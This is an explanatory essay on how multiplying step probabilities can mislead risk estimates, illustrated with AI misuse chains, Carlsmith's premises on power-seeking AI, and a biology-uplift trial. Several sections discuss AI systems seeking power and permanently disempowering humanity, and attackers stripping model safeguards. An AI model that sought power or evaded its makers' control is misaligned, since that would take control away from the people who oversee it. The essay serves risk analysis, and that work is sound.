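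It is hard to predict how much more persuasive a forecast becomes when steps are added. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) notes that studies have reliably found the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, for over 40 years. But the rate is 80% or more for some events and very low for others.

### Low as a prediction, high as a risk

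A chain of ten steps, each 90% likely, has about a 35% chance of reaching the last step, so anyone who predicts that it will get there will be wrong about two times in three. But 35% may still be a very high risk. People would not board a plane that had a 35% chance of crashing. Dowden counts a slippery slope argument as a fallacy if the probability of reaching the last step is "too low", and what counts as too low must depend on how bad that step would be. In his own outline of the fallacy, the last step is hell, and a 50% chance of going to hell would be a strong reason not to take the first step.

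## What if the steps are not independent?

If the steps are not independent, multiplying their separate probabilities usually gives the wrong probability for the whole chain. For ten steps that are each 90% likely, multiplying gives 35%, but the true chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

### The chain rule

The chance that several steps all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Mathematicians call this the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C, it is

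P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chain rule always holds because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. The shortcut P(A) × P(B) × P(C) assumes the steps are independent, so that P(B | A) equals P(B).

Suppose a traveller's first flight lands an hour late on 5% of trips. She misses her connection on 5% of all trips, but on 60% of the trips when the first flight is that late. Multiplying the two overall figures gives a 0.25% chance of both happening. The chain rule multiplies 5% by 60% and gives 3%, which is twelve times as high.

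Multiplying the estimates is correct even if the steps in the misuse chain depend on each other, as long as the analyst estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened. Six steps at 90% each then give 53%.

But evidence rarely comes in that form. For example, a survey of how often intruders get into company networks covers all intruders, most of whom never used a stripped model.

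One way to deal with this is to ask experts for conditional probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked for the chance that an attacker completes each stage of a cyberattack, given success at the stage before. That question is easier to answer than one with five or six conditions. Multiplying the answers gives the right overall probability as long as "success at the stage before" means the attacker has completed every earlier stage.

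### The highest and lowest possible totals

An analyst who knows only the separate probabilities can still work out how high or low the total could be. The limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and they hold however the steps depend on one another:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all *n* steps) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

If six steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Suppose there are 100 releases, and someone could check all six steps for each one, even after a step had failed. Each step fails in 10 of the 100. If the same 10 releases fail at every step, the other 90 lead to the harm. If no release fails at more than one step, 60 fail somewhere and 40 lead to the harm. With ten steps, the failures could be spread over all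 100 releases, so the range is 0% to 90%. Multiplying the steps gives 53% for six steps and 35% for ten, each of which is only one possible value in its range.

The range is narrow when every step is nearly certain. Six steps at 99% have a total between 94% and 99%, so it hardly matters whether they are independent. The range is proportionally much wider for unlikely steps. Six independent steps at 10% each have a one in a million chance of all happening, but the upper bound is 10%, which is 100,000 times higher. An analyst who gets a tiny total by multiplying several small numbers is therefore relying heavily on independence. A critic who points to one very unlikely step doesn't need that assumption, because the total can't exceed the probability of that step.

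### Attackers who differ in skill

Steps often depend on each other because they share a cause. Suppose half of would-be attackers are skilled and pass each of ten steps 99% of the time, while the other half pass each step 81% of the time. The average pass rate for any single step is 90%.

Suppose half of attackers are skilled and complete each of ten steps with probability 99%, while the other half are unskilled and complete each step with probability 81%. A skilled attacker then completes all ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and an unskilled attacker with probability 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. The average is 51%, well above the 35% we get by averaging the two groups at each step, which gives 90%, and multiplying across the ten steps.

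The reason is that unskilled attackers drop out along the way, so the people who reach the later steps are mostly skilled:

| Step | Skilled share of those who reach it | Chance of passing it | Chance of having passed every step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 55% | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 69% | 93% | 65% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% | 51% |

The tenth step is no easier than the first for either group. It has a 96% chance of success given nine earlier successes because those successes are evidence that the attacker is skilled. One earlier success is much weaker evidence. An analyst who took into account only whether the previous step succeeded would estimate about a 91% chance of success for each step after the first, and only 38% for the whole chain.

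The example illustrates a general fact, that the average of a power is at least the power of the average:

average of *pⁿ* ≥ (average of *p*)ⁿ

For two steps, the difference is the variance of *p*, which measures how spread out the attackers' chances are. Each group here is 9 percentage points from the average, and 0.09² is 0.0081, so the chance of passing two steps rises from 81% to 81.81%. The two sides are equal only when every attacker has the same chance. A similar result holds when the steps differ in difficulty, as long as whatever makes one step easier for an attacker doesn't make any other step harder.

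The gap is much larger when most attackers are likely to fail. Suppose a tenth of attackers have a 50% chance at each of three steps, and the rest have a 1% chance. The average chance at each step is 5.9%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.02%. The true average chance of completing all three steps is about 1.25%, some 60 times higher, and the skilled tenth accounts for almost all of it. For a rare and difficult attack, the average attacker is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and an analyst would learn more by estimating how many attackers are very capable.

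The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps a 90% chance and another gives each step 10%. Averaging their answers for each step gives 50% per step and 1.6% for the whole chain. Multiplying each expert's figures first gives 53% and one in a million, which average 27%. The second method is better if they disagree about something that affects every step, such as how useful the model is, because an expert who is right about one step will then probably be right about the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) keeps each expert's answers together by taking the values for the whole chain from a single expert in each run of the simulation.

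### Common causes in nuclear plants

Engineers who study nuclear accidents have long had to account for failures that share a cause. Suppose a reactor has three backup pumps, any one of which can keep it cool, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But a flood could disable all three, and so could a technician who makes the same mistake on each.

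The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1992 guidance on this problem, *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment*, defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Most of the plant risk studies completed shortly before then had found that such failures contributed significantly to the chance of damage to the reactor core. At the Surry plant in the United States, for example, a backup water system had three separate pump lines, two with electric motors and one with a turbine. Analysts identified a way for steam to block all three, despite the difference in how the pumps were powered.

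The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest happen independently. If β is 10% for the three pumps, the chance of losing all three is about one in a thousand, not one in a million.

The IAEA suggests a β of 10% for a first rough calculation, which engineers use to identify the components that need closer study. The model is also used outside nuclear power. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the method suggested in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, relies on it.

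This model also applies to a misuse chain, even though a failed pump contributes to harm and a failed link prevents it. Both harms require several things to happen together, since either all the pumps must fail or all the links must hold. When link failures tend to occur in the same cases, more cases are left with no failures, so the misuse chain is completed more often.

Suppose each of ten links has a 10% chance of failing, and half of that chance is shared. There is then a 5% chance that something breaks the whole chain at once. In the remaining 95% of cases, each link fails separately about 5.3% of the time, which brings its overall failure rate to 10%. The chance that all ten links hold is

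0.95 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 55%

The table compares this with other assumptions. Every link is 90% likely on its own in every row.

| How the links depend on one another | Six links | Ten links |
|---|---|---|
| No two links ever fail in the same case | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 53% | 35% |
| A tenth of the failure chance is shared | 56% | 38% |
| Half the attackers at 99% per link, half at 81% | 61% | 51% |
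| Half of the failure chance is shared | 69% | 55% |
| All links fail in the same cases | 90% | 90% |

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause breaks every link. A real cause might break only two or three. For example, lack of money could stop someone from renting computer chips and buying laboratory equipment, but not from finding a stripped model online. The IAEA warns that leaving out failures that affect only some of a plant's components makes accidents look rarer than they are. It also recommends modelling a specific shared cause directly whenever possible, and not counting it again in the general allowance.

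Plant engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. Nobody has comparable records for misuse chains, so the 50% in this example is only an illustration.

### What connects the links in a misuse chain

Skill, money and a better model can each make several steps more likely at once. A skilled attacker is better at both fine-tuning away a model's refusals and getting past a company's defences. A rich group can rent a cluster large enough to run the biggest models, hire specialists and keep going after a setback.

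The model itself may be the most important shared cause. A model that writes good software is probably also good at finding flaws in other people's software, planning, and explaining why an attempt failed. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), AI can make individual steps of a cyberattack more likely to succeed, let attackers work faster, make attacks possible for novices, and help coordinate the stages. If a new model is much more capable than expected, an analyst should therefore raise the estimates for several steps at once.

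Attackers' expectations can also connect the third link, use by someone who intends harm, with the fifth, a successful attack. Murray and colleagues point out that more people may try an attack when it is more likely to work, and that their method does not capture this. Fraud is an obvious example, since criminals tend to copy schemes that make money.

Other connections between the steps lower the total. For example, the people most able to carry out a terrible attack may be among the least likely to want to. Suppose one person in ten could carry out a certain attack with a model's help, and one in a thousand would like to. If ability and intent were independent, one person in 10,000 would have both. If intent were ten times rarer among capable people than in the whole population, only one in 100,000 would. An analyst who estimates the fourth and fifth links from tests on science graduates,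 and then applies the results to would-be terrorists, would miss this connection.

Skills are also specialised, so a person who is good at one step may be bad at another. Suppose an attack has a computing step and a laboratory step. Half the people who attempt it are programmers, who always manage the computing but succeed in the laboratory only 20% of the time. The other half are biologists, with the reverse success rates. Each step has a 60% success rate overall, and multiplying these gives 36%. But each attacker working alone has only a 20% chance of completing both. A programmer and a biologist working together would do much better, and so might a biologist with a model that can do the computing. Releasing such a model could therefore weaken the dependence between steps that kept the overall success rate low.

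An attacker's skill raises the chance that an attack succeeds, but it lowers the chance that the model gave help the attacker could not otherwise get, because an expert needs less help. A release may matter most for moderately skilled attackers, who have enough training to use the model's advice but still need some of the help it can give.

Defenders can make later steps less likely to succeed by reacting to earlier ones. If someone publicly posts a model with its safeguards removed, security teams can download it and test their own systems against it. After a first attack, software companies repair the flaw and banks watch for the same method. These reactions help most when attacks are frequent and visible and defenders have time to respond. They protect much less against a pandemic, because the first successful attack might be the catastrophe.

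Success at the second-to-last step can make the last step either less or more likely. Criminals often choose poorly defended targets, many of which are small, so the attacks that succeed may do less damage than attacks on larger targets would. But a group able to break into a power company is probably also able to do serious damage once inside.

For profitable cybercrime, the connections between steps that raise the overall estimate probably outweigh those that lower it, since money attracts capable people and pays for what they need. For mass killing, the balance is much less clear. Intent and ability may rarely go together, but a single group with both could account for nearly all of the risk. An analyst therefore can't use one general adjustment for dependence, and has to ask who would attempt each particular harm.

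### Common parents and copulas

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". One reason analysts make it is that they would otherwise have to estimate a connection for every pair of quantities. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. The six links of the misuse chain form 15.

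A Bayesian network makes this more manageable. It is a diagram in which each event or factor is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The first node is called the parent of the second. Each node has a table that lists the probability of each of its possible values for every combination of its parents' values.

When one factor affects several steps, the analyst can make it a parent of all of them. The mixed group of attackers is a small network like this, with skill as the common parent of ten steps. The steps are independent once we know whether an attacker is skilled, so we can multiply the probabilities within each group. We then average the two products, weighting each by its group's share of attackers. For the six-link chain with two levels of skill, an analyst would need six probabilities for each level and the share of attackers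 at each. These may be easier to estimate than 15 pairwise correlations.

This method also shows what evidence would change the answer. If investigators learned that most people who download stripped models are novices, the analyst could change the share of skilled attackers and recalculate the total. With a single figure of 90% for each step, it would not be obvious which figures to revise.

The tables in a Bayesian network grow quickly as a node gains parents. A step with five parents, each with two possible values, needs 32 probabilities. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network can't directly represent feedback, as Jackson and colleagues note. This is a drawback for a misuse chain, where attackers change their methods in response to better defences, and defenders respond in turn. One remedy is to draw separate nodes for each month or year, so that this year's attacks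 affect next year's defences, but the analyst then has many more numbers to estimate.

Analysts who suspect that steps are connected but can't name the cause can use a copula, a function that takes the separate probabilities of several events and returns the probability that all of them happen. The simplest copula multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the steps are independent. Another returns the smallest probability, called the upper Fréchet bound, which assumes that the steps happen together as often as their probabilities allow.

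An analyst can also take a weighted average of the totals for independent and fully dependent steps. With equal weights, ten steps at 90% each give (35% + 90%) ÷ 2, or about 62%. Each step's probability is still 90%, and only the assumed dependence between steps has changed. Murray and colleagues recommend a common parent when the shared cause is known and describe copulas as an option when it is not, although they left copulas out of their own cyberattack models for simplicity.

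An analyst who uses a copula still has to choose its form and weights, which set how strongly the steps are connected. Data on pairs of steps are not enough to make that choice. In the earlier table, when a tenth of the failure chance is shared, any two steps both succeed about 82% of the time, and the figure is the same for the mixed group of skilled and unskilled attackers. Yet the chance that all ten steps succeed is 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. To tell these cases apart, the analyst would also need to know how often attackers who get through the first several steps get through the rest.

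## Can splitting a danger into stages make it look too small?

Yes, because if a forecaster gives every stage a middling probability, the product will be small even when the danger is large. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, and ten give 0.1%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016. His example was a forecaster who had used six stages to argue that Donald Trump had almost no chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president.

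### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for forecasting elections, listed six stages that Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and put his overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied only 25%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

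Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that usually produce the fallacy:

1. People estimate the later stages from what they believe today, when they should ask what they would believe if all the earlier stages had happened.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't.
3. They avoid probabilities close to 1, so each extra stage lowers the total.

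Yudkowsky thinks Silver mainly made the first mistake. Silver was probably picturing the weak candidate he took Trump to be in the summer of 2015. But a Trump who was still winning the following March would have beaten a large field of rivals, and anyone who had watched this would have thought him a much stronger candidate. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know to make this adjustment tend to make it too small, because imagining a surprise affects us less than living through one.

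The third mistake is tempting for people who have read about overconfidence. A 74% chance of passing both remaining stages implies something like a 90% chance of passing one and an 80% chance of passing the other, and those figures might have sounded rash without a market to support them.

Silver's 2% and the market's 74% could both have been right, though, if Trump had about a 2.7% chance of getting through the first four stages, or roughly 41% for each. Yudkowsky accepts that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. The market's 74% was inconsistent with the 50% that Silver had given to each of the last two stages.

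Silver later criticised his own forecast. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that Silver had no statistical model and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him concluding that the early forecasts were overconfident, but also warning that one event is a poor test of a forecast and that people may overcorrect after a surprise. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver came to think he should have started at 10–12%. With six equally likely stages, raising the probability of each from 50% to about 69% multiplies the total by about seven, to 11%.

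### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented dispute about the fallacy concerns the danger that AI systems themselves take power from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided this danger into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

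Carlsmith knew about the fallacy and listed versions of all three mistakes as possible biases in his method. He called the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for this. He also warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must go a certain way for its conclusion to hold.

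Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this did not go far enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

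The forecaster Eli Lifland gives his own probabilities for the same premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of estimates that the company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Soares |
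|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
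| This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

The products range from 0.2% to 69%, so using six stages does not always produce a low estimate. In the table, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three.

Two results suggest that splitting a danger into stages lowers estimates. Soares gave 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with six premises. The superforecasters' direct estimate that all six premises would come true was 1%, five times the product of their medians. Neither result is strong evidence. Soares chose his numbers off the cuff, and part of the superforecasters' gap may come from multiplying medians across different people, which ignores how each person's answers are related.

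Soares suggests writing the opposite outcome as a chain too. For example, humanity's survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. That is inconsistent with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions weren't met, so this chain has the same weakness that critics found in his.

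He thinks some predictions do need many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. For other predictions, a good breakdown should make whatever connects the stages a separate stage. A forecaster in 2015 could have estimated how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, then estimated his chances if he was and if he wasn't. This is the common-parent method that analysts use for attackers' skill.

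### When the method works

Multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy in itself, because the chain rule is a theorem. Any mistake must be in the figures or in the claim that every stage is necessary. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post similarly complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" lets people dismiss a staged estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

Yudkowsky's post called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) gives a good defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, saying that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier steps and could see only one plausible route to revival. He admits that his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

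Kaufman points out that businesses successfully use staged estimates to predict how many website visitors will buy something. They multiply the share who look at a product, the share of those who put it in a basket, and the share of those who pay. This works well because each rate is measured among people who reached that step, so it is already conditional on the earlier steps. Silver had no such records for candidates like Trump, and nobody has them for the later steps of a misuse chain.

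Without records, the hardest part of estimating a later step is imagining the earlier ones correctly. If you doubt a colleague's predictions that a supplier and then its replacement will deliver late, and she is right both times, you have reason to trust her third prediction more, even if you still don't see how she makes them. Similarly, a sceptic who doubts the first four links of a misuse chain has to estimate the fifth for a world in which the people predicting misuse were right four times. Staged estimates are most likely to be too low when someone makes them to answer another person's prediction and keeps relying on their own view of the world at every stage.

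Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about a blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at 2.6%. The blogger listed five things that might prevent disaster, gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and said that each figure assumed the others had failed. Harms replies that stating this assumption is not enough. The blogger defended his doubts by taking "the outside view on each step", which Harms considers a general feeling of uncertainty that does not involve picturing a world where the earlier protections had failed.

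The same blogger also gave an 8% chance to disaster through people misusing AI, so the 2.6% covered only about a quarter of his total. Other routes made up a smaller share of Lifland's total. He put the risk from AI by any route at 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six premises.

### The same error in reverse

A long list of alternatives can make a danger look too large, just as a long list of requirements can make it look too small. If any of *n* events would be enough to cause disaster and someone gives each a 50% chance, the total approaches (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, which is 98.4% for six events. Soares noted this about an appendix in which Carlsmith had restated his argument as six ways things might turn out well.

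Harms gives the example of humanity surviving a century with superintelligent AI, which requires surviving every year of it. If the chance of survival is 99% each year, the chance of surviving all 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of disaster. Yet someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think 99% is a modest estimate for that year, and for every other.

The reluctance to use extreme figures distorts estimates at both ends of the scale. People write 90% in a list of requirements when they should write 99.9%, and 1% in a list of alternatives when they should write 0.01%. If a release could cause a disaster in a hundred independent ways, the total chance of disaster is 63% at 1% each, but only 1% at 0.01% each. People rarely write out such a list with numbers, and are more likely to say that a release could go wrong in dozens of ways and leave the listener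 to guess the total.

### Retries, routes and many attempts

A chain describes one attempt by one route. If an attacker can repeat a step or take another route, or if there are many attackers, the chance of harm is higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. In each case, the easiest method is to find the chance that every attempt fails and subtract it from 1.

If a step has a probability *p* of success each time, and the attacker can try it *k* times independently, the chance of at least one success is

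1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A step with a 50% chance of success has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. A second try at every step turns a chain of ten 90% steps into a chain of ten 99% steps, which raises the chance of completing the whole chain from 35% to 90%.

Attackers can repeat some links in the misuse chain far more easily than others. Someone fine-tuning the refusals out of a downloaded model can fail a hundred times in private and lose only time and computing costs. A failed attempt to break into a bank may alert its security team, and an arrest would prevent further tries. An analyst should also check whether a figure already includes retries. If 50% is the share of attackers who eventually manage the step, raising it to 87.5% would count the retries twice.

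The same method works when there are several routes to the same harm. A gang that wants to shut down a hospital's network might use a stolen password, a flaw in the hospital's software, or a supplier with access to its systems. If each route has a 35% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. So a critic of release can be right to expect the harm even though each route would probably fail.

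A very unlikely chain can still matter if many people attempt it. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of completing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is about 10% with 1,000 attempts, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000. The result depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of successes, so a tenfold error in the number of attackers matters as much as a tenfold error in their chance of success.

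Lifland thinks Carlsmith's format makes this easy to miss. It leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, but safety requires that nobody ever deploys one that would. In a misuse chain, someone might estimate the fifth link by imagining a typical attacker, then treat the answer as the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

### Opposite effects of a shared cause

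These formulas assume independence, and a shared cause changes their results in the opposite direction from its effect on a chain. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two events keep the same separate probabilities, any increase in the chance that both happen lowers the chance that at least one happens by the same amount. Two independent events, each with a 50% chance, have a 25% chance of both happening and a 75% chance of at least one happening. If they always happen together, both figures are 50%.

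Suppose half of hospitals have a defence that stops all three of the gang's routes, and at the rest each route works 70% of the time. Each route still works 35% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one works falls from 73% to about 49% (half of 1 − 0.3³).

The effect can be much larger when many people try. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method of attack works at all. If it does, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still one in 10,000, but 10,000 attempts give only about a 10% chance of any success, because they all fail if the method doesn't work.

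| What has to happen | If independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All of ten steps at 90% | 35% | 55%, if half of each step's failure chance is shared |
| At least one of three tries at 50% | 87.5% | 63.5%, if half the attackers succeed 90% of the time and half 10% |
| At least one of three routes at 35% | 73% | 49%, if half the targets can stop every route |
| At least one of 10,000 attempts at one in 10,000 | 63% | 10%, if the method has a 90% chance of being useless |

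The effect of a shared cause therefore depends on whether it connects the steps of one attempt or the attempts of different people. An attacker's skill connects the steps of that person's own attempt, but we learn little from it about how a stranger will do. Suppose a tenth of the people in a group have a 50% chance at each of three steps and the rest have a 1% chance. If 100 people from this group each try once, the chance that at least one completes all three steps is about 72%. Multiplying the average chances for each step would give 2%. A defence that every target uses connects different people's attempts, so it lowers the chance that anyone succeeds. The model's own ability connects both the steps and the people, so if it is worse than expected, thousands of attempts may fail for the same reason.

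### Testing a decomposition

Five questions help to tell a fair decomposition from a loaded one:

1. Does each figure describe a world in which the earlier steps have happened?
2. Does the author use figures such as 99% or 1% where the evidence supports them?
3. Is every step necessary, or could the harm happen by another route?
4. Do the figures describe one attempt, or everyone who might try over a stated period?
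5. Does the total stay roughly the same if someone merges or splits the steps, or writes the opposite outcome as a chain?

Suppose a sceptic gives each of the six links in the misuse chain a 50% chance and concludes that a release has a 1.6% chance of leading to a damaging extortion attack on a hospital. Testers have shown that the model can break into computer systems, and people have stripped the safeguards from similar models within days, so the first two links should be about 99% each. Criminals already extort money from hospitals, so the chance that at least one of them uses the model might be 95%. With the other three links still at 50%, the total is about 12%, more than seven times the sceptic's figure.

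The 50% for the fifth link should describe criminals who have had the model's help. It also matters whether the figure refers to one gang or to all of them, because if 20 gangs try and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. That chance is lower if the hospitals share a good defence. Gangs that would have broken in without the model belong in the baseline.

A critic can also make the estimate too high. Suppose he lists 20 ways in which someone could use a new model to start a pandemic, gives each a 10% chance, and calculates an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. All 20 depend on the first link in the chain, which is that the weights contain the hazardous capability. If the chance of that is 5% based on tests, and he chose the 10% figures assuming that the model has the capability, the total is 5% of 88%, or about 4.4%, and adding more scenarios could never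 raise it above 5%.

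## Do real multi-step tasks succeed as often as the multiplication predicts?

Real multi-step tasks sometimes succeed more often than the multiplication predicts. In a large laboratory trial of AI help for novices, nearly four times as many people completed three linked tasks as the separate success rates would predict if the tasks were independent. When AI systems do long tasks on their own, their success rate often falls with task length much as the multiplication predicts, but this can happen even if the steps are not independent.

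### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with practical biology. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate safety filters that developers usually add.

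Each person worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The three core tasks, of five in total, represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. All the materials were low-risk, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

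Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
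| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. For all but the last step of assembling DNA, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The models probably helped people get further, but not enough to make a clear difference in how many finished everything.

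### Multiplying the three core tasks

If the three core tasks were independent, 1.2% of the internet group (55.3% × 18.4% × 11.8%) and 2.0% of the model group (68.8% × 15.6% × 18.2%) would have completed all three. That is about one person in the internet group and one or two in the model group. Five people in the internet group and four in the model group actually did. Multiplying the separate rates therefore underestimates the internet group's success by a factor of more than five and the model group's by a factor of nearly three.

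Luck is unlikely to explain this. If the tasks were independent and these rates were exact, nine or more people would complete all three in only about one in a thousand such trials. Active Site writes that the chance of completing all three "is a product of the probability of success for each task". That is true if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier tasks, but the table gives the rates for everyone in each group.

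Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. Everyone who produced a virus had therefore already grown cells, so multiplying by the success rate for growing cells counts the same obstacle twice. Leaving that rate out raises the predictions to 2.2% and 2.8%.

Attendance was a shared cause. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and only four of them managed to grow the cells. The other 128 people, 64 in each group, came to at least 35 sessions. Using their success rates, and allowing for the prerequisite, the predictions rise again:

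| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from three separate rates | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Predicted, allowing for the prerequisite | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Predicted for regular attenders, allowing for the prerequisite | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Observed for regular attenders | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Even among regular attenders, about twice as many people finished as the multiplication predicted. Some of that may be luck, since the result depends on nine people, but differences in ability are a likely cause too. When Hong and colleagues compared several statistical models of the results, those that gave each participant a personal level of skill predicted success much better than those that treated everyone in a group alike. A standard reasoning test also predicted who managed to grow cells.

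The trial is therefore a real example of the dependence that arises when people differ in skill, but it covers only part of a misuse chain. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the core tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. The volunteers had no wish to harm anyone, and nobody was trying to stop them.

### Forecasts of the result

Most forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed in the trial and how much the models would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues had also needed a prediction to decide how many people to recruit.

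| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Planning figures for the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In one of these predictions, the planning estimates were much too high for two of the three tasks. Hong and colleagues allowed for a moderate correlation, 0.40, between growing cells and producing a virus. If they had assumed the tasks were independent, their estimates would have multiplied to 13% for the internet group and 31% for the group with models. They expected 53% and 58% to succeed at growing cells, which was close for the internet group and somewhat low for the group with models. But they expected 58.5% and 85.5% to succeed at assembling DNA, when the results were 18% and 16%, and 42% and 63% to produce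 a virus, when the results were 12% and 18%.

Two bad estimates out of three made the total for the model group almost eight times too high. If the planners had known the true rate for each task but assumed the tasks were independent, their prediction would have been too low, at 1% or 2%.

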